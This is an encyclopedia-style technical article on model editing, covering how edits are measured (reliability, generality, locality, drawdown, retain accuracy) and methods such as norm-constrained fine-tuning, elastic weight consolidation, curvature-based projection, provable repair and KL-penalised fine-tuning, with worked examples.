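# Model editing: correcting a trained neural network by constrained fine-tuning, learned editors and concept-level weight changes

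## What an edit must achieve and how it is measured

Model editing means changing the weights of a trained neural network to correct a particular mistake without changing the rest of its behaviour. Many papers call it knowledge editing, especially when the mistake is a wrong fact in a language model. Developers need it because they find errors after releasing a model, and because answers that were right at training time go out of date. Researchers have edited image classifiers and translation systems as well as language models.

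The standard example is a question about a head of government. Slides for the talk *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) show the language models T5, BART and GPT-3 answering "Theresa May" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", although Boris Johnson had replaced May in 2019. The right answer has changed several times since. Andy Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 (British government, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*, 2026). Without outside help, a model whose training data stop before that date will name a former prime minister. Suppose its operator wants it to answer "Andy Burnham". The question paired with the wanted answer is the *edit example*.

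### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of weights, and $\theta$ denotes the whole collection. Given an input $x$, the network computes a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each possible output $y$. In the simplest case, its answer $f(x;\theta)$ is the most probable output. A language model produces longer answers one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

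The *loss* puts a number on how wrong the network is on one example. A common choice is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the wanted output. If the model gives "Andy Burnham" a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9; at a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore lowers the loss:

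$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Training takes many such steps over many examples. *Fine-tuning* means taking more of these steps, starting from the trained weights and usually on a small amount of new data.

### Why the obvious remedies fall short

The operator could add the corrected example to the training data and retrain from scratch. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) rejected this option in *Editable Neural Networks* because it requires too much computation. Retraining a large language model takes far more computation than fixing one wrong answer justifies, and most people who run such a model could not repeat its training anyway.

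A lookup table is a simple alternative to editing the model. It stores problem questions with their correct answers and overrides the model whenever one of them comes in. This leaves all other answers unchanged, but the model still gives its old answer to a reworded question, such as "Who is the UK PM?" Looser matching helps up to a point. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the editing method MEND, tested a cache that compared the model's internal representation of a new input with the stored one and returned the stored answer if the two were close enough. The cache gave the right answer more than 99% of the time on short factual questions but failed almost completely on long encyclopedia passages. It was also sensitive to the permitted distance. On the short questions, doubling that distance lowered the model's accuracy on other inputs by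 22 percentage points, and halving it lowered the success rate to 70%.

SERAC, a more elaborate version of the lookup table, works much better. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained one small network to judge whether a stored edit is relevant to a new question and another to answer if it is. The combination beat the weight-changing methods they compared it with. But the original network remains uncorrected, so whoever runs it must also run the memory and both extra networks.

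That leaves fine-tuning on the edit example alone, taking gradient steps until the model answers "Andy Burnham". The problem is that the loss covers only this question, while in most architectures every prediction depends on all the weights, as Sinitsin and colleagues point out. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) reports two ways this fails. Fine-tuning only the first layer of a fact-checking model always corrected the edit example, but the correction carried over to only 42% of paraphrases. Fine-tuning all the layers raised this to 96%, but also changed about 13% of the model's verdicts on other claims. In a question-answering model, fine-tuning all the layers changed about 32% of the other answers.

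Some of this poor record may come from how researchers ran the procedure. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) blame the practice of optimising each correction fully before starting the next. They instead cycled through all the corrections repeatedly in small batches, as ordinary training does, and chose more carefully which weights to tune. They made 100,000 edits this way without loss of general abilities. Batching requires multiple corrections, however, so it can't help an operator who has only one wrong answer to fix, such as one about the prime minister.

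### The edit scope and its border

Some outputs besides the one in the edit example ought to change. In the SERAC paper, Mitchell and colleagues define the *edit scope* as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. For the Burnham edit, the border runs like this:

| Input | Place | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK PM? | In scope: a paraphrase | "Andy Burnham" |
| True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister | In scope: a consequence | "False" |
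| What team does Messi play for? | Out of scope: unrelated | Same output as before |
| Who is the deputy prime minister? | Out of scope: a hard neighbour | Same output as before |

The edit example is $(x_e, y_e)$, the original weights are $\theta$ and the edited weights are $\theta'$. An edit has *reliability* if the edited model gives the desired output on the edit example, $f(x_e;\theta') = y_e$. It has *generality* if the edited model also gives the other inputs in the scope their own correct outputs ("False" in the second row of the table). It has *locality* if the outputs for inputs outside the scope don't change, $f(x;\theta') = f(x;\theta)$.

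Locality is measured against the model's old output, whether or not that output is true. In the UK's 2026 change of government, for example, Andy Burnham removed the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, and made Louise Haigh First Secretary of State, effectively the deputy's post (Associated Press, *UK leader Burnham gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters*, 2026). A model that still names Lammy is therefore out of date on the deputy as well as the prime minister. But "the prime minister is Andy Burnham" does not imply who the deputy is, so a local edit leaves Lammy in place, and changing the answer to Haigh takes a second edit.

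An edit should not make the model name Burnham as the deputy, but errors of that kind do occur. In the MEND paper, Mitchell and colleagues edited a small T5 model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, and the edited model then named him as vice president too. They also edited a larger T5 model to name Opel as the maker of the Astra. That model still attributed the Mustang to Ford, but it attributed the Golf and Ford's F-150 pickup to Opel. Edits can also fail to carry over to every rewording of a question. After a correction about who designed the Burj Khalifa, the larger model gave the new answer to one rewording and an old wrong answer to another, clumsier one.

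Mitchell and colleagues attributed the overreach to easy locality examples. They had drawn theirs at random, and a random question is far more likely to concern something unrelated to the edit, such as Messi's club, than something closely related, such as the deputy prime minister. Their generality tests were also easy, because most inputs were automatically generated paraphrases. A model can pass those without being able to answer "Is Boris Johnson a private citizen?" after learning that Johnson is prime minister.

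### The measures

*Edit success*, as the MEND paper defines it, combines reliability and generality in one figure. It is the edited model's average accuracy on the edit example and on inputs drawn from its "equivalence neighbourhood" $N$, which in practice means the paraphrases:

$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\, N \cup \{(x_e,y_e)\}}\; \mathbb{1}\left[f(x;\theta') = y\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An edit that works on its own example and on four of nine paraphrases scores 0.5. This average does not show whether the failures were on the edit example or on the paraphrases. De Cao and colleagues measure the two separately, using *success rate* for the edit examples and *equivalence accuracy* for the paraphrases.

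Locality has several measures, and they can disagree badly. The most sensitive compares whole probability distributions by means of the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as the edited model gives less probability to outputs that were likely under the original. Suppose the original model gives Barcelona 0.7 and Paris Saint-Germain 0.3 on the question about Messi. If an edit shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02 and the answer is still Barcelona. If the edit swaps them, the divergence is about 0.34 and the answer changes. KL divergence can therefore detect changes in probability that have not yet altered any answer, which matters when other software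 uses the probabilities themselves. For answers of many tokens, the sum over possible outputs has too many terms to compute, so researchers approximate it, for instance by computing the divergence only along the tokens of a reference answer.

The other three measures depend only on the model's answers. Let $\text{acc}$ be the share of correct answers on a test set outside the edit scope.

- *Drawdown* is the plain fall in accuracy, $\text{acc}(\theta) - \text{acc}(\theta')$. Free text has no single correct continuation, so there drawdown is the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. (A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens.)
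- *Retain accuracy* is the share of unrelated inputs on which the edited model still gives the original model's prediction, right or wrong.
- *Performance deterioration* is one minus the ratio of the accuracies, $1 - \text{acc}(\theta')/\text{acc}(\theta)$.

The names of these measures vary between papers. In *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) use "drawdown" for the ratio formula, so drawdown figures from different papers may not be comparable. They also list "efficacy", "specificity" and "paraphrase" as other names for reliability, locality and generality. De Cao and colleagues instead use "generality" to mean a method's ability to edit models that had no special preparation.

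These measures can differ widely for the same edit. Suppose the original model correctly answers 8,000 of 10,000 test questions outside the edit scope, and an edit breaks 60 of the correct answers and repairs 50 of the wrong ones. The edited model gets 7,990 right, so accuracy falls from 80.0% to 79.9%. Drawdown is 0.1 percentage points and performance deterioration is $1 - 7{,}990/8{,}000$, or 0.125%. Yet at least 110 predictions have changed, so retain accuracy can be no higher than 98.9%. It may well be lower, because some of the 1,950 questions answered wrongly both before and after the edit may have changed from one wrong answer to another. If 300 did, retain accuracy drops to 95.9%, while drawdown and deterioration stay the same. The Mexican case was also a change from one wrong answer to another, since the model's answer about the vice president was already wrong before the edit, so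 the damage does not affect accuracy.

Real gaps are sometimes much larger. In the question-answering experiment of De Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning all layers gave a performance deterioration of 4.5% but a retain accuracy of only 67.6%. The MEND paper reports drawdown below 0.001 on T5 models for almost every method it tested, including plain fine-tuning. It suggests that the models may not have finished learning to answer questions, so each edit also gave them a little extra training. Gains from this training can cancel losses in the total accuracy.

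De Cao and colleagues prefer retain accuracy because operators may have analysed and tested a model's existing predictions at length, and any change undermines that work. Retain accuracy therefore counts the 50 repairs in the example as damage, along with the 60 breakages. Someone who cares only about the number of right answers can reasonably use drawdown. But drawdown alone cannot distinguish an edit that changed no predictions from one that repaired and broke many in roughly equal numbers, so reporting only drawdown does not establish locality in the strict sense.

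Edits are still usually judged on reliability, generality and locality. *ROSE* (2026), which deals with models that take both images and text, and *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) report all three, and both measure locality against the original model's output. *KLOD* (2026) adds a fourth score, the average result on five general benchmarks. This is sensible because many edits in a row can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through later training. Like much of the field, *KLOD* scores answers token by token at the target positions, which adds to doubts about whether such tests detect a real correction.

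### The original problem and four ways of solving it

Mazzia and colleagues credit Sinitsin and colleagues with first posing the problem, in 2020. In that formulation an editor is a function that takes the weights $\theta$ and a constraint $l_e$ and returns new weights $\theta'$ for which $l_e(\theta') \le 0$. For a classifier the constraint can be

$$l_e(\theta') = \max_y \log p_{\theta'}(y \mid x_e) - \log p_{\theta'}(y_e \mid x_e),$$

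which reaches zero exactly when the wanted label has the highest probability. Reliability means satisfying the constraint, and locality means changing as few other predictions as possible. A further requirement, efficiency, keeps the time and memory for an edit small; without it, retraining would do. Their simplest editor was ordinary gradient descent that stops as soon as the constraint holds. They tried it 1,000 times on an image classifier with an error rate of 6.3%, each time starting from the original weights and assigning a random label to one test image. An edit took three or four steps on average and shifted the error rate on the whole test set by an average of 3.8 percentage points, a heavy price for one picture.

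Later work has tried to reduce this drawback in four main ways. Fine-tuning with a parameter-space constraint takes gradient steps on the edit example but limits how far the weights may move. Fine-tuning with a function-space constraint instead limits how much the outputs change on locality data, a sample of unrelated inputs, and leaves the weights otherwise free to move. Learned editors use practice edits to train either the network itself or a separate one in advance, so that a single correction later produces a good weight change. Direct rewriting alters the weight matrix of a chosen layer so that the layer treats one concept as another, for example a snowy road as an ordinary one.

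## Fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights move

Gradient descent on an edit example alone does damage because nothing in its loss refers to any other input. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, began with the problem they would have liked to solve instead. Let $D_M$ hold $m$ sentences that express the changed facts, and $D_R$ hold $n$ sentences that express all the facts that should stay. The ideal edited weights $\theta'$ solve

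$$\min_{\theta'}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in D_M} L(x;\theta') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x' \in D_R}\big(L(x';\theta') - L(x';\theta)\big) \le \delta$$

The model should fit the new facts as closely as possible while its average loss on the remaining facts rises by no more than a small amount $\delta$.

Enforcing that limit takes a lot of computation, because each training step requires a check that runs the model on evidence for every remaining fact. T-REx, one of the two datasets in the paper, has about 1.28 million training sentences for 34,039 facts, so nearly all the computation for changing 32 facts would go to facts that should not change. For a large language model, nobody could write out $D_R$ in full.

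Zhu and colleagues therefore swapped the limit for a cheaper one. The loss varies continuously with the weights, so weights close enough to the originals give nearly the original loss. Their practical problem bounds the distance:

$$\min_{\theta'}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in D_M} L(x;\theta') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta' - \theta\| \le \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a distance between two sets of weights rather than an amount of loss. The calculation no longer uses the remaining facts, so the amount of computation depends only on the number of changed facts. The usual weakness of a parameter-space constraint like this one is that a short move in a sensitive direction can still change many outputs.

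### Projected gradient descent

The algorithm is ordinary fine-tuning with one extra operation after each step.

1. Draw a batch of sentences about the changed facts and compute the gradient of their average loss.
2. Take a training step. Zhu and colleagues used Adam, a common version of gradient descent that scales the step separately for each weight.
3. Measure how far the weights now lie from the originals. If they are outside the limit, move them to the nearest point inside it. This move is the projection.
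4. Repeat with the next batch.

The distance always runs from the original weights, so many small steps cannot add up to a large change.

The nearest point depends on how one measures distance. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its permitted region is a ball, and the projection shrinks the whole change by a single factor:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \theta + (\theta' - \theta)\,\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\delta}{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2}\right\}$$

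The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any single weight. Its permitted region is a box, and the projection clips each weight on its own:

$$\theta'_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \min\{\max\{\theta'_i - \theta_i,\, -\delta\},\, \delta\}$$

Suppose three weights have moved by 0.0030, −0.0010 and 0.0005, and $\delta$ is 0.002. The $L_2$ length of this change is about 0.0032, so the $L_2$ projection multiplies each change by 0.62, giving 0.0019, −0.0006 and 0.0003. The $L_\infty$ projection cuts the first change to 0.0020 and does not alter the other two.

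In a large network, the same $\delta$ allows much more total movement under $L_\infty$ than under $L_2$, because $L_\infty$ limits each weight separately while $L_2$ limits the combined change. One block of BERT-Base, the 2018 language model in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments, has about 7 million weights. If each moved by 0.002, the $L_\infty$ distance would be 0.002 and the $L_2$ distance about 5.3. Zhu and colleagues found $L_\infty$ consistently more stable but did not explain why. The Adam optimizer may be part of the reason, since it tends to move all the weights by similar amounts, which suits a separate limit on each weight.

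The choice of $\delta$ matters a great deal. The figures below are for changing 32 facts in a BERT-Base model by fine-tuning only its first block. Before the change, the model answered 28.85% of all the questions correctly.

| Limit $\delta$ | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% |
| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% |
| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% |
| None | 75.00% | 0.30% |

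The model keeps almost all its old knowledge but learns few of the new facts when the limit on how far its weights can move is tightest. Without a limit, it learns most of the new facts but forgets nearly everything else.

Zhu and colleagues chose the $\delta$ that gave the highest plain average of accuracy on the changed facts and accuracy on the unchanged ones. Measuring the second accuracy requires a sample of questions about unchanged facts, so the method needs locality data to set $\delta$, though not for training. The average also counts 32 changed facts as heavily as about 34,000 unchanged ones, which favours a looser limit than most operators would want.

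### What the limit achieved on BERT

BERT-Base has 110 million weights and fills in blanked-out words, so these results are now of historical interest only. Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on T-REx, which raised its accuracy to 50.50%. They then picked 32 facts and gave each a new object, drawn at random from objects of the same relation. For example, the birthplace of the dancer Natalie Lowe might change from Sydney to London. Training used Wikipedia sentences about Lowe with the place blanked out, and the test used a differently worded sentence, so accuracy on the changed facts measures some generality as well as reliability.

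Tuning the last of the model's 12 blocks without a limit gave 82.50% accuracy on the changed facts and 1.12% on the rest. Tuning the same block with the $L_\infty$ limit gave 77.84% and 43.40%. The limit lowered accuracy on the changed facts by about five points but preserved most of the model's other knowledge.

The remaining damage was heavy. Accuracy fell from 50.50% to 43.40% across some 34,000 facts, a loss of about 2,400 right answers, or nearly a hundred for each of the roughly 25 successful changes. An operator correcting the prime minister's name would not accept that much damage.

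Tuning one well-chosen block worked better than tuning the whole network. The last block was best for editing 32 facts in the model already fine-tuned on T-REx, while the first was best for editing more facts or for starting from the plain pretrained model. The best limit $\delta$ for one block can be larger than the best $\delta$ for all of them, so a single-block edit is not just a restricted version of a whole-network edit.

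Accuracy fell as the number of changed facts rose from 32 to 2,048, and it fell fastest on the unchanged facts. At 512 changes, fine-tuning the first block preserved the unchanged facts better than fine-tuning any other single block, but accuracy was still only 21.06% on those facts, compared with 72.85% on the changed ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of one block.

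Adding unchanged facts to the training batches helped little. With 32 facts changed by training the last block, it raised accuracy on unchanged facts from 43.40% to 46.47% but lowered accuracy on changed facts from 77.84% to 74.31%. With 512 changed facts, it raised both accuracies slightly when the last block was trained, but lowered accuracy on unchanged facts when the first or sixth block was trained. Each batch was split evenly between changed and unchanged facts, but over ten passes through the changed facts the model saw only about a tenth of the evidence for the unchanged ones. Without a limit on how far the weights moved, mixed batches did not prevent forgetting at all.

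Storing facts in a separate memory did not remove the need to change weights either. Zhu and colleagues tested FaE, a larger model that stores facts in an explicit table. When they updated just the table, FaE gave the new answer for only 46.88% of changed facts, while its accuracy on other facts stayed at 60.38%. Tuning the weights that connect the table to the output raised the success rate to 75.00% but lowered accuracy on the other facts by three percentage points.

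### Protecting the weights that matter most

An $L_\infty$ limit gives every weight the same freedom, although some weights affect far more answers than others. *Elastic weight consolidation* takes this into account. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, designed it for networks that learn one task after another. Adapted to an edit, it minimises

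$$L_e(\theta') + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (\theta'_i - \theta_i)^2$$

where $L_e$ is the loss on the edit example, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection and $F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$. To estimate $F_i$, one runs the original model on old data, computes the gradient for each example, squares the entry for weight $i$ and averages over the examples. A weight with a large $F_i$ is one whose movement quickly changes the model's predictions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.05 if its importance is 10 and 0.0005 if its importance is 0.1.

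The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The old data makes some weight settings more probable than others, and this probability distribution contains everything the old data can contribute to later learning. It is too complicated to compute, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a bell curve centred on the old weights. The curve is narrow for important weights and wide for the rest. Its width comes from the *Fisher information* matrix, and $F_i$ is one of the diagonal entries. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the penalty.

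One experiment tested the importance-weighted penalty on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. Plain training forgot the first task as it learned the second. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the second task properly. Penalizing changes more heavily for weights that were important to the first task let the network learn the second task and retain the first.

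Zhu and colleagues point out that editing is harder than learning a new task in one respect, because a changed fact contradicts something the model already learned and a new task usually doesn't. They tried Fisher information on BERT and found it no better than the plain $L_\infty$ limit. This may be because they computed their estimate in batches of 128. If gradients are averaged over a batch before they are squared, positive and negative entries cancel, and important weights can look unimportant.

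Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, computed the importances one example at a time and got a clearer benefit. Their method uses the same penalty but calculates the change to a layer's weight matrix by formula instead of by gradient steps. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 99.9% of the edits held, whether the penalty used Fisher importances or treated all weights equally. On neighbouring facts, which should not change, the importances raised the score from 72.2% to 75.7%. Replacing the top 1% of importances with the layer's median value removed about half of that gain. Fifty exam questions were enough to estimate the importances fairly well.

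The gain is modest, and other tests in the same paper suggest that limiting the overall size of an update accounts for most of it. AlphaEdit, an influential editor, combines a size penalty with a projection intended to remove changes that would disturb known facts. When Yang and colleagues switched off the projection, the results hardly changed, but raising the size penalty from $10^{-5}$ to 10 rescued edits that had otherwise collapsed. Sparse updates did poorly in the same comparison. With RECT, which keeps only the entries of an update that are largest relative to the weights they alter, just 34% of the edits held on Llama-3.

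### Projecting the update onto safer directions

Importances for single weights miss combinations. Two weights may each be sensitive on their own, yet moving them together in the right proportion may leave the output almost unchanged. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, looked for such combinations. They returned to the ideal problem, with its limit on added loss, and approximated the added loss on a reference sample by

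$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta' - \theta)^\top H\, (\theta' - \theta)$$

The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The higher the curvature in a direction, the less the weights can move that way before the loss rises sharply. Zhu and colleagues had derived a similar expression in 2020, but calculating the full matrix took too much computation.

For a large language model, $H$ has billions of rows and columns, so CrispEdit approximates each layer's share of it from two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. It computes these matrices once, for example on Wikipedia text. At every fine-tuning step, it splits the gradient into components along the curvature directions, removes the high-curvature ones and applies the rest. Ikram and colleagues also chose a measure of lost capability that has no first-order term at the original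 weights, so using $H$ to approximate this measure doesn't require a model trained all the way to a minimum.

The table shows what share of 3,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct held, with and without a question-answering context in the prompt. It also gives scores for following instructions (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Method | Edits, with context | Edits, without context | IFEval | GSM8K |
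|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| LoRA | 9.1 | 18.7 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

LoRA restricts the update to a product of two thin matrices. This preserved the model's general abilities, but few of the edits succeeded. The single-layer method from *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* did much better, although its success rate dropped when Ikram and colleagues increased the number of edits to 10,000. They attribute the drop to the limited capacity of one layer, the same explanation Zhu and colleagues gave for BERT. CrispEdit tunes five layers and still performed well after 10,000 edits.

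CrispEdit did not get the best result on every test. On a dataset of recent Wikipedia facts, 73.9% of AlphaEdit's edits held without the context, compared with only 28.4% of CrispEdit's, though AlphaEdit's mathematics score fell to 58.0. CrispEdit also depends on reference data. A sample of 100 texts was enough to protect general abilities, but removing the projection altogether did serious damage.

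Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's projection, applied strictly, forbids more weight changes than it needs to, but Yang and colleagues found that it forbids almost none at its default setting. A strict projection leaves too little room to fit the new facts. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by tightening the threshold, which protected neighbouring facts better but sharply reduced the success of the edits. In practice, users therefore loosen the projection until it forbids almost no changes.

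Researchers also disagree about which directions to protect. Some fine-tuning methods avoid the directions in which a weight matrix is largest, assuming that these hold the model's main abilities. *Fora* (2026) argues that a given ability does not necessarily use the large weights, and derives the protected directions from the activations (the layer's internal signals) that appear when the model uses that ability.

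### Finding the smallest change that is certain to work

None of the methods above guarantees that an edit will succeed, because the limit may be too tight or gradient descent may stall. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) instead made the correction a hard requirement and minimised the size of the weight change. For a classifier, the requirement might be that the score for "fox squirrel" exceeds every other score on a particular photograph.

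Solving this problem directly is intractable, even for one layer. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Changing a weight that leads into such a unit affects how strongly the unit responds and can also switch it on or off. Each switch changes the formula linking the weight to the output.

Sotoudeh and Thakur separated the two effects by making two copies of the network. One copy keeps its original weights and only determines which units are on. The other computes the output using those on–off settings, and only its weights change. The output for an input $x$ then depends in an exactly linear way on the change $\Delta$ to any one layer:

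$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x \Delta$$

Here $J_x$ contains the gradients of the outputs with respect to that layer's weights. Finding the smallest $\Delta$ in the $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or the $L_\infty$ norm becomes a linear program, which software can solve efficiently.

Their own example is a tiny network with one input and one output. It returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repaired outputs must lie between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. Writing out the linear formula for three of the first layer's weights and simplifying gives

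$$0.6 \le \Delta_2 \le 1$$

$$0.8 \le 1.5\,(\Delta_3 - \Delta_2) + \Delta_4 \le 1$$

The solution with the smallest $L_1$ norm is $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 \approx 1.13$ and $\Delta_4 = 0$, which gives outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

For a finite list of inputs, the guarantee covers feed-forward networks with almost any activation function. If the chosen layer has no solution, the algorithm proves that none exists. For networks built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, the guarantee can also cover infinitely many inputs at once, such as every image on the line between a clear digit and a foggy one. The algorithm does this by checking only the corners of the regions in which the network is linear, which is practical when the inputs lie on a line or plane but not when they span many dimensions.

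The proof guarantees the smallest possible change only for one layer of the two-copy network, which differs from the original architecture and takes somewhat more computation to run. More importantly, the smallest change in the weights may not be the smallest change in behaviour. The proof also does not cover inputs outside the specification, so generality and locality must be tested experimentally.

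Repairs had decent locality in the experiments when the layer was well chosen. One experiment used an image classifier that originally classified only 18.6% of 752 misleading photographs correctly. Repairing the best layer fixed all 752 with a drawdown of 5.3 points. Fine-tuning every layer also fixed them all, but with a drawdown of 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the batch size. Fine-tuning one layer with a norm penalty and early stopping caused no drawdown but left accuracy on the photographs almost unchanged, at 18–19%. The advantage of repair was less clear on foggy digits. Repairing the second layer raised accuracy on new foggy images by 42.9 points with 2.4 points of drawdown, while well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 60.0 points with 3.2 points of drawdown.

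Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to transformers in *WARP*. They point out that earlier provable methods for transformers changed only the final classification layer, which often has too few weights to satisfy many corrections at once, so they edited the layer before it. Their program minimises the weight change while requiring a positive margin both on the inputs to repair and on a list of inputs whose predictions must stay the same. Because the layer's output is not linear in its weights, they had to use a linear approximation, update it after each round and check the final network directly. On two text classifiers, every repair succeeded and every listed prediction stayed the same.

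*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, moves the edit to the output layer of language models that generate text. Nothing non-linear follows that layer, so for a given preceding text, the difference between two tokens' scores is exactly linear in the layer's weights. A low-rank update with a cap on its total size can therefore guarantee that an acceptable token outscores an unwanted one by a margin. The guarantee applies at only one position in one text, and the method still has to regenerate the full continuation to check whether the edit helped.

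Proofs that cover every possible input exist only for much smaller models. For piecewise-linear models up to a simplified transformer, *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses an exact solver to prove that an edit removes one skill and preserves another on all token sequences. For a transformer with the standard non-linear parts, it computes only bounds. The paper also proves that no finite set of deterministic tests on a model's inputs and outputs can certify that a skill is gone.

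## Fine-tuning with a limit on how far the outputs move

Most of the methods above limit how far the weights move, although an operator wants to preserve the outputs. A function-space constraint directly limits how far the outputs move on locality data. The ideal problem described by Zhu and colleagues would protect the outputs on every fact that should stay the same, but they set it aside because it required too much computation.

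### The objective

The simplest version adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\min_{\theta'}\; L_e(\theta') + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{loc}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $L_e$ is the loss on the edit example, $D_{\text{loc}}$ is the locality data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty compares the edited model with the original model rather than with true answers, so the locality data need no labels. KL divergence is never negative, so an improvement on one question cannot cancel damage to another, whereas it can under a limit on average loss.

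Mitchell and colleagues ran this method as a baseline for MEND:

1. Compute the loss on the edit example.
2. Draw a new locality example, run the original and edited models on it, and compute the KL divergence between their outputs.
3. Add the two terms and take a gradient step.
4. Repeat until the model gives the wanted output, for at most 100 steps.

They multiplied the edit loss by 0.01, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 100$, and by 0.001 for the language model GPT-J. With a larger weight on the edit loss, the penalty had little effect.

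The KL penalty does not change the first step of fine-tuning. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, before the weights move, so its gradient is also zero, and the penalty can only pull the weights back on later steps. This is a weakness for small edits, since De Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning often needs just one step to change an answer.

De Cao and colleagues preferred a hard limit, requiring the divergence to be at most a margin $m$. They enforced it by replacing the fixed $\lambda$ with a multiplier that rises while the divergence exceeds $m$ and falls once it is below. A small $m$ keeps the outputs closer to the original model's but can make training fail, so they started with a loose margin and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of edits succeeded. For fact-checking, the margin went from 0.1 to 0.001.

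The order of the two models in the KL term matters when the change is large. Suppose the original model gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. One edit nearly eliminates the second answer, giving 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Another promotes the third, giving 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. With the original model first, as in the formula above, the divergence is 1.57 for the first edit and 0.32 for the second. With the edited model first, the values are 0.62 and 0.82. The usual order therefore penalises removing a likely answer more than promoting an unlikely one. Reinforcement learning usually uses the opposite order, which suits training on text sampled from the current model. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) analyses an objective of this kind.

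### Estimating the divergence on text, and what it costs

A fact-checking model has two possible outputs, so its KL divergence takes one line to compute. For an answer of many tokens, the divergence splits into a sum over positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

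Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the tokens so far. The sum gives the exact divergence only when averaged over answers sampled from the original model, and sampling takes time. De Cao and colleagues instead used a short list of the original model's most probable answers. Mitchell and colleagues used the reference answer from the dataset and averaged the divergence over its tokens. For example, when the question asked which fictional work Dennis Rickman is a character in, they compared the models at each token of "EastEnders".

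The question-answering model in both papers gets only 22.1% of held-out questions right, so the reference answer is often not the one it would give. The comparison at the first token is still valid because it covers every possible first token, but comparisons at later tokens may depend on preceding words that the model would never have produced. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from the model would be more principled, but argue that using the reference answers takes less computation and works well enough in practice.

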